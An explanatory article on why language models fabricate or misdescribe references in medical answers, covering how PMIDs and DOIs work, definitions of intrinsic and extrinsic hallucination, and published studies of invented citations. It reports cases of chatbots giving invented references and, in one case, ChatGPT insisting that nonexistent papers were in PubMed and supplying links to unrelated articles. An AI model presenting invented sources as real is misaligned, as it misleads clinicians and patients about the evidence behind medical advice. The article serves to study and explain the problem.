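# Why language models invent references in medical answers: intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in clinical use

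## What a medical reference contains and how a language model produces one

Doctors, researchers and patients put medical questions to large language models, which are programs that generate text, and the answers often include references to journal articles. Some of these references are wrong, either because the article does not exist or because its authors, date or database number differ from those given. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models without access to web search in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. One model gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study on adipose (fatty) tissue, but the PMID of a paper on orthodontics. A PMID is the number that PubMed, a public index of medical articles, assigns to each article record.

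Researchers call such errors hallucinations, meaning fluent model output that is false or unsupported by the material it should be based on. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict material supplied to the model, while extrinsic hallucinations are claims that the material neither supports nor contradicts. One answer can combine a correct title with a wrong number because of what the parts of a reference are and how a model writes them.

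### The parts of a reference

The National Library of Medicine's *Samples of Formatted References for Authors of Journal Articles* shows the style that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends. One sample cites a 2009 *BMJ* study of older people who returned to hospital with adverse drug reactions.

| Field | Value in the sample | What fixes the value |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Zhang M, Holman CD, Price SD, Sanfilippo FM, Preen DB, Bulsara MK | The byline, in its printed order |
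| Title | Comorbidity and repeat admission to hospital for adverse drug reactions in older adults | The authors' wording |
| Journal | BMJ | Where the authors published |
| Date | 7 January 2009 | When the article appeared |
| Volume | 338 | The journal's running count, which follows the date |
| Pages or article number | a2752 | The journal's own numbering |
| DOI | 10.1136/bmj.a2752 | The publisher's choice, within a few rules |
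| PMID | 19129307 | The order in which records enter PubMed |

The National Library of Medicine, a US government library, runs PubMed, a free, searchable database of citations and abstracts. It holds no full articles, though many records link to a copy elsewhere. Every record has a PMID, a number of one to eight digits that the library does not reuse after deleting the record. PubMed assigns these numbers in sequence as new records come in, according to the University of Zurich's library guide *PMID (PubMed Identifier)*.

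That sequence makes part of a PMID guessable. Five of the library's sample references with PMIDs date from January to March 2009. They cover adverse drug reactions, blood-pressure measurement, an eye disease, vaccination against human papillomavirus, and fluoride in children's dental fillings, yet all five PMIDs lie between 19129307 and 19329464. Anyone who has seen enough references from early 2009 could guess that a PMID from those months starts with 19, but could not work out the other six digits from the article's subject, authors or journal. Because the numbers run in sequence, an invented PMID in the right range will usually lead to a real record, on whatever subject entered the database at that point. This may be why a reference with a cardiovascular title had the PMID of an orthodontics paper.

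A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent identifier that links to a published work. Publishers register most DOIs for journal articles with Crossref, a membership organisation that keeps a record of each work's details and requires a unique DOI for every record. Crossref advises publishers to make the last part of the DOI, the suffix, opaque, with no journal initials, page numbers or dates. It also warns against number sequences because outside services may try to predict DOIs that nobody has registered. Not all suffixes are opaque. The *BMJ* sample contains the journal's name and the article number, so someone familiar with the journal could write most of that DOI without having seen it. A DOI that opens a page shows only that a record exists, and Crossref states that a DOI is no sign of the work's value or accuracy.

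Journal names are much easier to guess, because the same names recur across many references and an article's subject narrows the choice to a handful. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, write short papers on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references. Only 2% of the invented journal articles named a journal that did not exist. GPT-4 gave the wrong journal for 4% of the real articles it cited, and a wrong volume, issue or page number for 13% of the real articles and book chapters.

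### Predicting the next token

A language model writes in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a short run of digits. At each step the model takes all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. The program picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole passage of *n* tokens is the product of these steps:

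P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor measures how well a token fits the text before it, not whether an article with those details exists.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives high probability to text that people wrote. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why this process leaves some kinds of error behind. Statements in the training text are not labelled true or false. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow, but arbitrary facts that rarely appear in the text follow no pattern. OpenAI compares this to training a program on millions of labelled pet photographs. The program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels were the animals' birthdays, it would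 always make mistakes, however advanced the algorithm, because birthdays are essentially random.

A language model can reproduce the last six digits of a PMID, the number that identifies an article in PubMed, if its training text repeated that exact string often enough, but it cannot work them out from the rest of the reference.

### One reference, field by field

Suppose a doctor asks a model without search for a cohort study on repeat hospital admissions for adverse drug reactions in older people. The *BMJ* article in the table would be a good answer, but suppose the model's weights retain little information about it.

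Medical references open with the authors, so the model writes the names before the title. "Zhang M" is a likely start, partly because of that faint trace and partly because the surname is common in medical bylines. The true second author is Holman, but many other names are more probable after "Zhang M", and the model writes one that often appears in articles on drug safety. Topaz and colleagues found that when models get a real paper's authors wrong, they usually give the correct first author followed by invented coauthors. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* (Fiorillo, 2026), an editorial on biomedical publishing, reports that invented references also often bear the names of established researchers in the field.

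The model then generates the title. The doctor's question already contains most of the words such a title would use, and the model arranges them in the usual form, producing "Recurrent hospital admission for adverse drug reactions in elderly patients: a cohort study". In this example, no such article exists. Several journals would suit the title, including *BMJ*. After "BMJ", the model generates a year, and 2009 is as plausible as the years around it.

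From here the fields constrain one another. The journal and year determine the volume, since *BMJ* references from early 2009 have volume 338. The article number follows the journal's format at the time, a letter and four digits, but the model guesses the digits. The DOI repeats them, because the most probable continuation of the familiar string "10.1136/bmj." is the article number that the model has just written. The PMID begins with 19, to match the date, and the model guesses the remaining six digits.

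The fields of the finished reference are consistent with one another because the model computed each one from those before it. The title fits the question, the journal fits the title, the volume fits the year and the DOI fits the article number. A doctor therefore cannot detect the invention by comparing the fields, only by searching outside the answer. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer produce that reasoning in the same way, so without a search the extra text adds no new source for a missing number.

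The same procedure produces a correct reference when the model has learned an article so well from the training text that its real details are also the most probable ones. Other answers, like the one about adipose tissue, fall between these extremes because the weights determine the exact wording of the title but not the PMID.

### Memory and retrieval

A model's parametric memory is what it can reproduce from its trained weights without looking anything up. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for computer science references from parametric memory alone. They point out that models working this way cannot distinguish confident recall from confident fabrication. They also treat a reference as a set of interdependent fields, each of which can be wrong for separate reasons. This fits the mixture of right and wrong details in the adipose-tissue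 case better than classifying whole references as true or false.

Retrieval means fetching documents or database records when a user asks a question and giving them to the model. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common arrangement. Software cuts the source texts into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It then finds the chunks closest to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. Other systems search the web or PubMed and add the results.

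Search makes a large difference for references. If it finds the right record, the correct PMID is in the model's input, and copying eight digits from there is far easier than reproducing them from the weights. But the search may find the wrong record or none, and unless the software copies the reference directly from the database, the model still writes it token by token. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three models with web search on 931 papers, about a quarter of them from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and *JAMA*. The models were given each paper's title and first author and asked for a complete reference in a machine-readable format. Only 50.9% of the results were correct in every field, though this was a strict test, with up to nine fields to get right.

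A chatbot that can search may not search every time, so the same product may answer one question from parametric memory and another with retrieval. Unless the screen shows a search, the reader may be unable to tell which it did.

### Fabricated, misdescribed and unsupported

A fabricated reference has a title that matches no existing work. The invented cohort study above is an example, even though *BMJ* is a real journal and Zhang M is a real author.

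A misdescribed reference points to a real work but has one or more details wrong, such as the author names, year or identifier. The adipose-tissue study with the orthodontics PMID is one example. In the same test, another model gave the correct title of an immunotherapy paper with the identifier of an economics paper.

Not all published studies draw this line in the same place. Fiorillo separately classifies "chimeric" references, which combine elements of several real records, such as real authors with the wrong title. If references are classified by title, a chimeric reference counts as misdescribed if its title exists and as fabricated if it doesn't. Walters and Wilder (2023) accepted a work as real only when both title and authors matched or nearly matched, while Topaz and colleagues (2026) went by the title. A reference with a real title and entirely invented authors would therefore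 have counted as fabricated in the first study but not in the second. Such differences in rules may explain part of any difference between published rates.

An unsupported citation names a real work for a claim that the work does not support. Suppose a model cites the 2009 *BMJ* study, with every field correct, as proof that a pharmacist's review of prescriptions prevents repeat admissions. The study followed patients to see who came back to hospital and did not test such reviews. Checking the title, DOI and PMID would not reveal the error. Someone would have to read the article and compare it with the claim. *Prompt matters*, a 2024 study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, a urological condition, had a separate category for citations to real sources in which two reviewers could not find the cited information. The reviewers also allowed for links that led to a different page from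 the one named but where the information did appear.

A model can also decline to give a reference and say that it cannot give a reliable one. It might tell the doctor in the illustration that repeat admissions are common among older patients with several illnesses, add that it cannot confidently name a specific study, and suggest search terms for PubMed. The doctor still has to find the study, but is not misled by a false reference.

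### How clinicians use references

Clinicians look at references because their own knowledge is not always enough to judge an answer. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands described checking a model's output by rereading it, challenging the model with further questions and relying on gut feeling. They also looked up the references to see how reliable the source was and what methods it had used, which gave them a sense of security. One doctor chose Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, because it lists its sources. Whether this sense of security is justified depends on how thoroughly they check. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, a reader needs to establish separately that the source exists, that it supports the specific claim, and that it suits the patient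 and the decision at hand. A PubMed search usually shows within a minute whether a journal article exists. To find out whether the article supports the claim, a doctor often needs the full text, which PubMed does not hold and which may be behind a paywall. Many patients lack the time, database access or specialist knowledge to attempt this.

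## Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, and where invented references fall

Researchers in automatic summarisation, where a program always has a source document, first distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add claims not found in it. The two terms became less clearly defined once people began asking models questions without supplying a document.

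### Comparing a summary with its source

Computer vision researchers once used "hallucination" as a positive term for filling in plausible detail in a blurred or incomplete image, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the current negative sense to a 2019 machine translation paper on translations unrelated to the source text.

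Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the intrinsic–extrinsic distinction to programs that condense a BBC news article into a single sentence. They counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it was "not supported by the input document". They accepted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article. They defined intrinsic hallucinations as "consequences of synthesizing content using the information present in the input document", and extrinsic hallucinations as "model generations that ignore the source material altogether".

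One article used by Maynez and colleagues reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. A program described Khan as a former mayor. This was an intrinsic hallucination because the program combined a name and an office from the article in a way the article did not support. Another program added that the election was in 2016, which was correct but extrinsic because the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues called correct additions factual hallucinations and considered them acceptable if they improved the summary.

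For each of 500 articles, three trained annotators read summaries by four programs, all now obsolete, and a sentence written by a BBC journalist. Depending on the program, between 63% and 72% of the summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination that all three annotators marked, and between 17% and 20% contained an intrinsic one. The journalists' sentences had the highest extrinsic rate, 73%, because they introduced the articles and often gave true information that the rest of the text left out. An extrinsic statement can therefore be true, although more than 90% of the programs' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

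Two years later, a survey by Ji and colleagues defined an intrinsic hallucination as "generated output that contradicts the source content" and an extrinsic one as "generated output that cannot be verified from the source content", meaning that the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If an article on COVID-19 vaccines does not mention China, a summary that adds that China has begun clinical trials contains an extrinsic one. They also noted that extrinsic output is not always wrong and can supply useful background. Most researchers still treat it with caution because they cannot verify it from the source.

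These two sets of definitions usually agree, but not always. *AgenticSum* (2026), a paper on summarising clinical text, gives an excerpt from a hospital note about a patient who was well "until 10 days ago", when headaches began. The model's summary describes "a 10-year-old male", though the excerpt does not state the patient's age. Maynez and colleagues would call the error intrinsic, because the model seems to have taken the number 10 from the note and misused it. Under Ji and colleagues' definition it is extrinsic, because nothing in the excerpt confirms or rules out an age of ten. The definitions agree on two other errors in the same summary. It reports a benign tumour as the pathology result, although the note lists the result as pending, and this error is intrinsic. It also mentions metastatic disease, which appears nowhere in the excerpt, and this error is extrinsic.

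Ji and colleagues also distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied source, from factuality, which is agreement with real-world facts. If a hospital record lists the wrong dose of a drug, a summary that copies the dose is faithful but not factual. A summary that gives the correct dose without noting the change is factual, but it is no longer faithful to the record.

### Comparing an answer with the training data

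People often ask chatbots medical questions without supplying a document. With no source to compare, every statement in the answer counts as extrinsic, whether right or wrong, so the label can't distinguish one statement from another. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on the 2022 survey, changed the standard of comparison in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for language models. They define an extrinsic hallucination as "a generation which is not consistent with the training data" and which the input can neither support nor refute. An intrinsic hallucination is "a generation which is not consistent with the input context".

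HalluLens explains intrinsic hallucination as content that contradicts the input or is not supported by it. Unsupported content overlaps with what the survey called extrinsic. If a summary of a patient's note adds that the patient lives alone, which the note does not mention, the addition is extrinsic by the survey's definition but could be intrinsic by HalluLens's.

The main purpose of the change was to separate hallucination from factuality. Bang and colleagues objected to surveys that had stretched "hallucination" to cover any conflict with real-world facts, because a model can be wrong without departing from its training data or input. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Games, about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo in 2021. The answer is false but matches the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination.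 In another, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to that document. "Paris" would be factually correct, but they count it as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. Their example of extrinsic hallucination is a description of Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong.

A model that recommends a treatment from the outdated version of a guideline that changed after its training gives bad advice, but it does not hallucinate under the training-data definition. A correct reference that the model recalls from training, with no document supplied, is not a hallucination under that definition either, though under the source-text definition it is extrinsic and true.

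A reference that a model invents from memory is extrinsic under both definitions, because no supplied document mentions the article and the training data cannot contain an article that nobody wrote. The one exception comes from Bang and colleagues' definition, under which output is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. If enough published papers cite an invented article and a later model is trained on those papers, it can repeat the reference without hallucinating in their sense, even though the article still does not exist.

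The training-data definition is also hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. They test models with short factual questions from its pages and with questions that require long answers. In a third test, they use questions about things that do not exist, to see whether the model declines to answer. They generate new questions for each evaluation so that developers cannot train on the answers. The source-text definition is easier to apply when checking medical references, because the checker can compare the answer with the documents the model received and search PubMed for everything else.

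### A discharge note and five outputs

A made-up example shows how the source-text definition works in practice. A doctor gives a model this discharge note:

*Woman, 78, came in after a fall. Blood pressure low on standing. Stopped amlodipine, continue ramipril. Urine culture pending. GP to check blood pressure in one week.*

The doctor also pastes in the abstract of a trial of 400 older patients, in which a pharmacist's phone call after discharge did not reduce readmissions within 30 days. The doctor then asks for a summary with advice and references. The table classifies five sentences from the model's answer.

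| Model output | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "She should continue amlodipine and ramipril." | Intrinsic | The note records that doctors stopped amlodipine. |
| "She lives alone." | Extrinsic | The note does not mention her home. The statement may be true. |
| "The attached trial found that a pharmacist's phone call reduced readmissions." | Intrinsic | The supplied abstract reports no reduction. The trial is real within the example, and every detail of its reference may be correct. |
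| "A 2017 trial, 'Withdrawal of amlodipine after a first fall', found fewer falls in the following year." | Extrinsic | Neither the note nor the abstract mentions this trial. A search finds no such title, so the reference is fabricated. |
| "Stopping amlodipine prevents further falls, as a 2009 *BMJ* study of repeat admissions showed." | Extrinsic | The doctor did not supply the *BMJ* study. It exists, but it followed patients over time and did not test stopping a drug, so the citation is unsupported. |

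Whether a hallucination is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on what was in the model's input. If the chatbot had first searched for the *BMJ* study and added the full text to its input, the same sentence about amlodipine would be an intrinsic hallucination, because it would misreport a document in that input. If the search had added only the abstract, the sentence would be harder to classify, because the full article might contain results that the abstract omits.

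Errors in the details of a reference follow the same rule. A wrong PMID is an extrinsic error if the model guessed it from memory and an intrinsic error if the model miscopied it from a PubMed record in its input. Extrinsic errors can still occur after a search. A model with ten retrieved records in its input can cite an eleventh article from memory, and that article may not exist.

Fully describing a faulty reference therefore takes two labels. The first ("fabricated", "misdescribed" or "unsupported") describes what is wrong with the reference. The second ("intrinsic" or "extrinsic") describes how the reference relates to the material the model received, which helps a developer decide what to repair. A better search might help if the model never had the record, but not if the model miscopied a record that the search had found.

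### A false detail in the question

Both definitions are hard to apply when the input itself is false. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians validated the cases, and the team ran them through six models, collecting 5,400 outputs. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. Rates ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompting method. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered the average across models from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, falling from 53% to 23% with that prompt, so the 50% to 82% range cannot include this lower result. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw from token selection,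 made no significant difference.

Suppose one of these cases lists a raised level of a blood protein that does not exist, and a doctor asks for the likely diagnosis. If the model repeats the raised protein among the patient's findings, it is wrong about the world but faithful to the input, so the source-text definition does not count this as a hallucination. If the model also explains that the protein points to an autoimmune disease, that claim is false, and it is extrinsic because the case neither supports nor contradicts it. Omar and colleagues did not count repetitions and explanations separately.

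In HalluLens, a faithful model should answer "Mars" when a document places the Olympics there, but a model that accepts a question's false assumption that a bookshop exists is hallucinating. A patient case with an invented protein resembles both examples, because it is a document and also part of a question about real medicine.

How a model should handle the protein depends on what the doctor asked for. A summary should rest on the case, so it should include the protein, preferably with a remark that the test is unfamiliar. Diagnostic advice should also rest on medical knowledge, and if the model finds no such protein in that knowledge, it should point this out before interpreting the result. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the health system's chief AI officer likewise calls for tools that can spot dubious input and respond with caution.

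The same thing can happen with references. A patient may give the title of a 2018 trial and ask what it concluded, when no such trial took place. If the model answers with a sample size and a result, it has invented findings for the false title the patient supplied. Searching for the title before answering would expose the problem.

Every case in Omar and colleagues' study contained a planted false detail, so their rates do not estimate how often models mislead doctors in ordinary use. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review of such tests, classifies the design as not mimicking real-world conditions, citing "Intentional Misrepresentation". Invented laboratory tests are presumably rare in real records, but wrong details are not, and doctors have described models that treated them as correct.

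### Conflicting uses of the two terms

*Development and Evaluation of a Hallucination Awareness Scale for Healthcare Professionals* (Tandon, 2026) describes one such doctor. In an emergency setting, an AI system suggested acute kidney failure because of a high creatinine level, a sign that the kidneys are clearing waste poorly. The doctor found that the result came from an earlier admission and had been attached to the wrong visit.

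Tandon defines extrinsic hallucinations as those that originate in external information sources, such as poor data or inconsistencies in clinical records, and intrinsic hallucinations as those that come from internal biases and patterns. Tandon therefore classifies an error by its cause, whereas Maynez, Ji and Bang classify it by its relation to a text. If a model repeats an error from a clinical record, Tandon would call the result an extrinsic hallucination, but under the source-text definition the model is faithful to the record. A reference invented because of patterns in the model's weights would be intrinsic for Tandon and extrinsic for the other three.

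After 12 interviews, Tandon surveyed 452 health professionals. The main result was that awareness of extrinsic hallucinations had a significant effect on their confidence in a diagnosis, while awareness of intrinsic ones did not. By Tandon's definitions, this result concerns awareness of bad data, though readers who know the terms from summarisation research might think it concerns awareness of invented content. However, Tandon's examples do not always fit those definitions. One interview in the "extrinsic" group concerns an AI-generated radiology report that labelled a benign calcification as early cancer, but the doctor did not trace the mistake to faulty records.

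Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit of references from ten models, reverses the definitions in HalluLens. Naser reports that HalluLens defines intrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data and extrinsic hallucination as deviation from the input context. Naser still reaches the usual conclusion that a reference invented without retrieval is extrinsic, because the model had no source material to ground it in. Elsewhere, Naser uses "intrinsic" in a third sense, something like "spontaneous". None of the ten models gave formal citations unless a prompt asked for them, and Naser concludes that hallucination seems "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic". This third sense does not concern whether an invented reference contradicts a supplied text.

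Some of the confusion goes back to the survey. Ji and colleagues observed that research on question answering had no standard definition of hallucination, and that most of it treated world knowledge as the source. By that standard, a false answer from memory contradicts its source and counts as intrinsic. *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, describes intrinsic hallucinations as unfaithful to "the training data or input text", which combines two standards of comparison in one term. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucination by comparison with the training data but illustrates it with the survey's example of Chinese vaccine trials. A model could easily have learned about those trials in training, so the example fits only the source-text definition. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, credit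 the training-data definition to Ji and colleagues, who defined both types relative to the source.

These mix-ups matter because methods for detecting one type may fail on the other. Hajji and colleagues tested several methods on six small open models. Some involved asking the model the same question repeatedly and measuring how much its answers differed. This worked for extrinsic errors, such as wrong facts from memory and descriptions of non-existent things, but generally failed for intrinsic ones, such as answers that went beyond a supplied passage. A plausible reason is that a model with no firm memory of a fact gives different answers each time, while a model that misreads a passage may repeat the same error. Repeated questioning might therefore expose an invented article but miss a misreported abstract. Hajji and colleagues detected intrinsic errors more successfully by measuring how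 strongly the model's internal calculations drew on the supplied text as it wrote each token.

Later evidence makes these signals look less dependable. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of a model's uncertainty on four tasks, one intrinsic and three extrinsic. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The study used three small models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, so the figures may not carry over to current systems. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) found that general-purpose detectors struggled with summaries of conversations between patients and clinicians. For one test set, the researchers produced hallucinations by removing facts from the source conversations. A detector's performance on that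 set did not reliably predict how well it caught errors that models made unprompted.

### Sorting clinical errors by type and by harm

A hospital that uses a model to write notes needs to know what kind of error the model made, not only whether it contradicts the source, because leaving out a negative test result and inventing a prescription call for different responses. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) therefore developed finer categories in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, and counted any sentence without evidence in the transcript as a hallucination. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

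Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 were hallucinations, or 1.47%. The team sorted them into four types:

- **Fabrication (43%)**: the note contains information for which the transcript has no evidence.
- **Negation (30%)**: the note denies a clinically relevant fact.
- **Contextual (17%)**: the note mixes topics that are unrelated in the consultation.
- **Causality (10%)**: the note speculates about the cause of a condition without explicit support.

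Negations are closest to intrinsic hallucination, and many fabrications would be extrinsic. Asgari and colleagues found negations the most worrying because they contradicted what the doctor and patient had said, and someone who reads the note later cannot tell which version is right.

The team also graded each error by harm. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 were major, or about one for every five notes. This figure and the 1.47% of sentences describe the same notes, although this one sounds worse. For each major error, the team then combined its likelihood with the severity of its possible consequences, which ranged from a minor upset for one patient to the deaths of several. Medical device manufacturers assess hazards in a similar way.

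Omissions fall outside the intrinsic–extrinsic distinction because they neither contradict the source nor add to it, so a summary with no hallucinations can still leave out an allergy. GPT-4 omitted 3.45% of the transcript sentences, and 17% of those omissions were major.

Results varied widely around the average rate, depending on how the same model was used. With one prompt, the notes for 25 consultations contained four major hallucinations, and with a revised prompt they contained one. When the team instead had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose to 25. In a separate comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's. The authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the initial prompts, and newer models have long since replaced GPT-4. The study is more useful for its method, and for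 showing how much a prompt can matter, than as an estimate of error rates in late 2026.

Other researchers have classified clinical errors differently. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), annotators marked individual words as unsupported, contradicted or incorrect facts. They checked facts about the patient only against the hospital's account of the stay, so they didn't have to read the entire record, but they allowed general advice such as taking medicines as prescribed. Most hallucinations were unsupported facts, so the protocol divides these into nine subtypes. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) describes another scheme, which separates errors about medical events, errors in their timing, and faulty reasoning about correct information. This scheme suits discharge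 summaries, where a correct event with the wrong date can mislead the next doctor.

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of medical tasks and names 12 types of hallucination. Its "input-conflicting" type, such as prescribing amoxicillin to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy, matches intrinsic hallucination. Invented references come under "research hallucination", such as citing a Phase III trial that never took place. They could also come under "memory-based hallucination", which covers inaccurate recall, such as citing a non-existent guideline. The list is useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong, but a count based on it would depend on how annotators resolved such overlaps. Kim and colleagues also use "factual hallucination" to mean an incorrect statement of fact, whereas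 Maynez and colleagues had earlier used it to mean a correct one.

Published rates are hard to compare for the same reason. Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, found hallucinations in 19.7% of 5,543 answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, even though the model had the relevant textbook passage in its input. Asgari and colleagues' rate was only 1.47%, but they counted sentences without support in a transcript, while Colelough and colleagues counted whole answers and used a definition that includes inaccurate or irrelevant output and failure to follow instructions. Colelough and colleagues adopted this definition because they believe research on medical question answering has no broadly accepted one.

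Grading by harm is useful for invented references too, although Asgari and colleagues designed their scale for clinical notes, which rarely cite articles. The harm depends mostly on the claim the reference accompanies. A wrong PMID beside a correct and well-known dose wastes a few minutes of a doctor's time, but an invented trial that appears to justify a dangerous dose could change a patient's treatment. A count of fabricated and misdescribed references would give both errors the same weight.

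## Documented cases of invented titles, PMIDs and references in medical answers

Within three months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, doctors were publishing examples of medical references it had invented. Researchers have since tested dozens of models and classified anywhere from zero to 98% of the answers or references as invented. The results vary partly because the models differ, and partly because of what the researchers asked, whether the model could search, and what they counted as invented.

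### Two invented references

Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), in *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*, asked the chatbot how homocysteine, an amino acid that builds up in the body in some inherited disorders, weakens bones. ChatGPT named three mechanisms. Two were right, but the third, which involved vitamin K, was wrong. When the doctors asked for references to check it, ChatGPT gave five. None of the titles existed, and every PMID belonged to an unrelated paper. The table shows one of these references.

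| Field | ChatGPT's reference | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Kallajoki M, et al. | Alkaissi and McFarlane did not trace the name |
| Title | Homocysteine and bone metabolism | No such article |
| Journal | Osteoporos Int | A real journal, *Osteoporosis International* |
| Date, volume and issue | October 2002, 13(10) | Fits the journal's numbering for that month |
| PMID | 12352394 | A real record, for a urology paper on titanium staples |

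The urology paper also dates from October 2002, so the invented reference had a PMID in the right range for its date. When the doctors asked for more recent references, ChatGPT returned the same list with different years, and the PMIDs again belonged to other papers.

In a second example, from *Learning to Fake It*, Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023) asked ChatGPT about the effect of haloperidol, an antipsychotic, on intensive care patients with delirium. One of its references was "Haloperidol in critically ill patients with delirium: a randomized, placebo-controlled trial", but no article has that title. They had taken the question from a real trial, "Haloperidol for the Treatment of Delirium in ICU Patients", which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published at the end of 2022, more than a year after the model's training data ended. The drug, the patients and the type of study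 in the invented title were all plausible, and a reader who vaguely remembered the real trial could easily have accepted it.

When one of the researchers could not find two papers ChatGPT had cited on metformin and joint replacement and asked it to confirm them, it replied that both were in PubMed and supplied links, which led to unrelated articles. *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *JMIR Medical Education*, describes how ChatGPT, in the journal's own test, cited a review of mobile apps that the journal had never published. The two DOIs it gave for the review opened unrelated papers from the same publisher.

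### The first counts

Gravel and colleagues put 20 medical questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and followed each answer with "Do you have references for this?" They had planned to rate how relevant the references were, but they could not find the first six, so they counted how many existed instead. ChatGPT had fabricated 41 (69%) of the 59 they checked. Every title suited its question, and 56 of the 59 references named an author or organisation with a record in the field. Only three of the 42 references to journal articles were real and free of errors.

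Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers (*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, 2023). They classified 54 of the 115 references (47%) as fabricated and found errors in another 53, leaving eight entirely correct. In radiology, Wagner and Ertl-Wagner asked for references to support the chatbot's answers (*Accuracy of Information and References Using ChatGPT-3*, 2024). Walters and Wilder, who compared the early studies, report that Wagner and Ertl-Wagner could not find 64% of the 343 references in PubMed or on the open web.

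Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, reported a much lower figure. They had ChatGPT write 50 research proposals with 178 references and could not trace 28 of them (16%). Their test was lenient, because they accepted a reference as real if a search turned up any part of the article. In another 41 cases, the article existed but the DOI was wrong. Walters and Wilder give the study's rate as 17% (28 of 168) because they count only journal articles, which excludes seven websites and three books.

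These figures are historical, since newer models have replaced all the versions involved. Walters and Wilder had already found that the rate could change quickly from one version to the next. On the same 42 topics, most of them outside medicine, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

### Twenty-six models and 69 passages

Topaz and colleagues released the broadest recent test in September 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields, including cardiology, oncology and public health. They replaced one reference in each passage with a placeholder and asked 26 models to supply the complete missing reference, with a title, authors, journal, year and a PMID or DOI. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, and were released between March 2023 and May 2026. None could search the web.

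The team used two versions of the prompt, repeated the runs, and tried two temperature settings where the developer allowed it. This produced 24,518 usable responses. The task is closer to helping an author finish a manuscript than to answering a patient, but both require the model to supply a reference for a medical statement.

A program searched for every generated title in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. It ignored capital letters and punctuation, and scored the similarity of two titles as

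similarity = 2*M* / *T*

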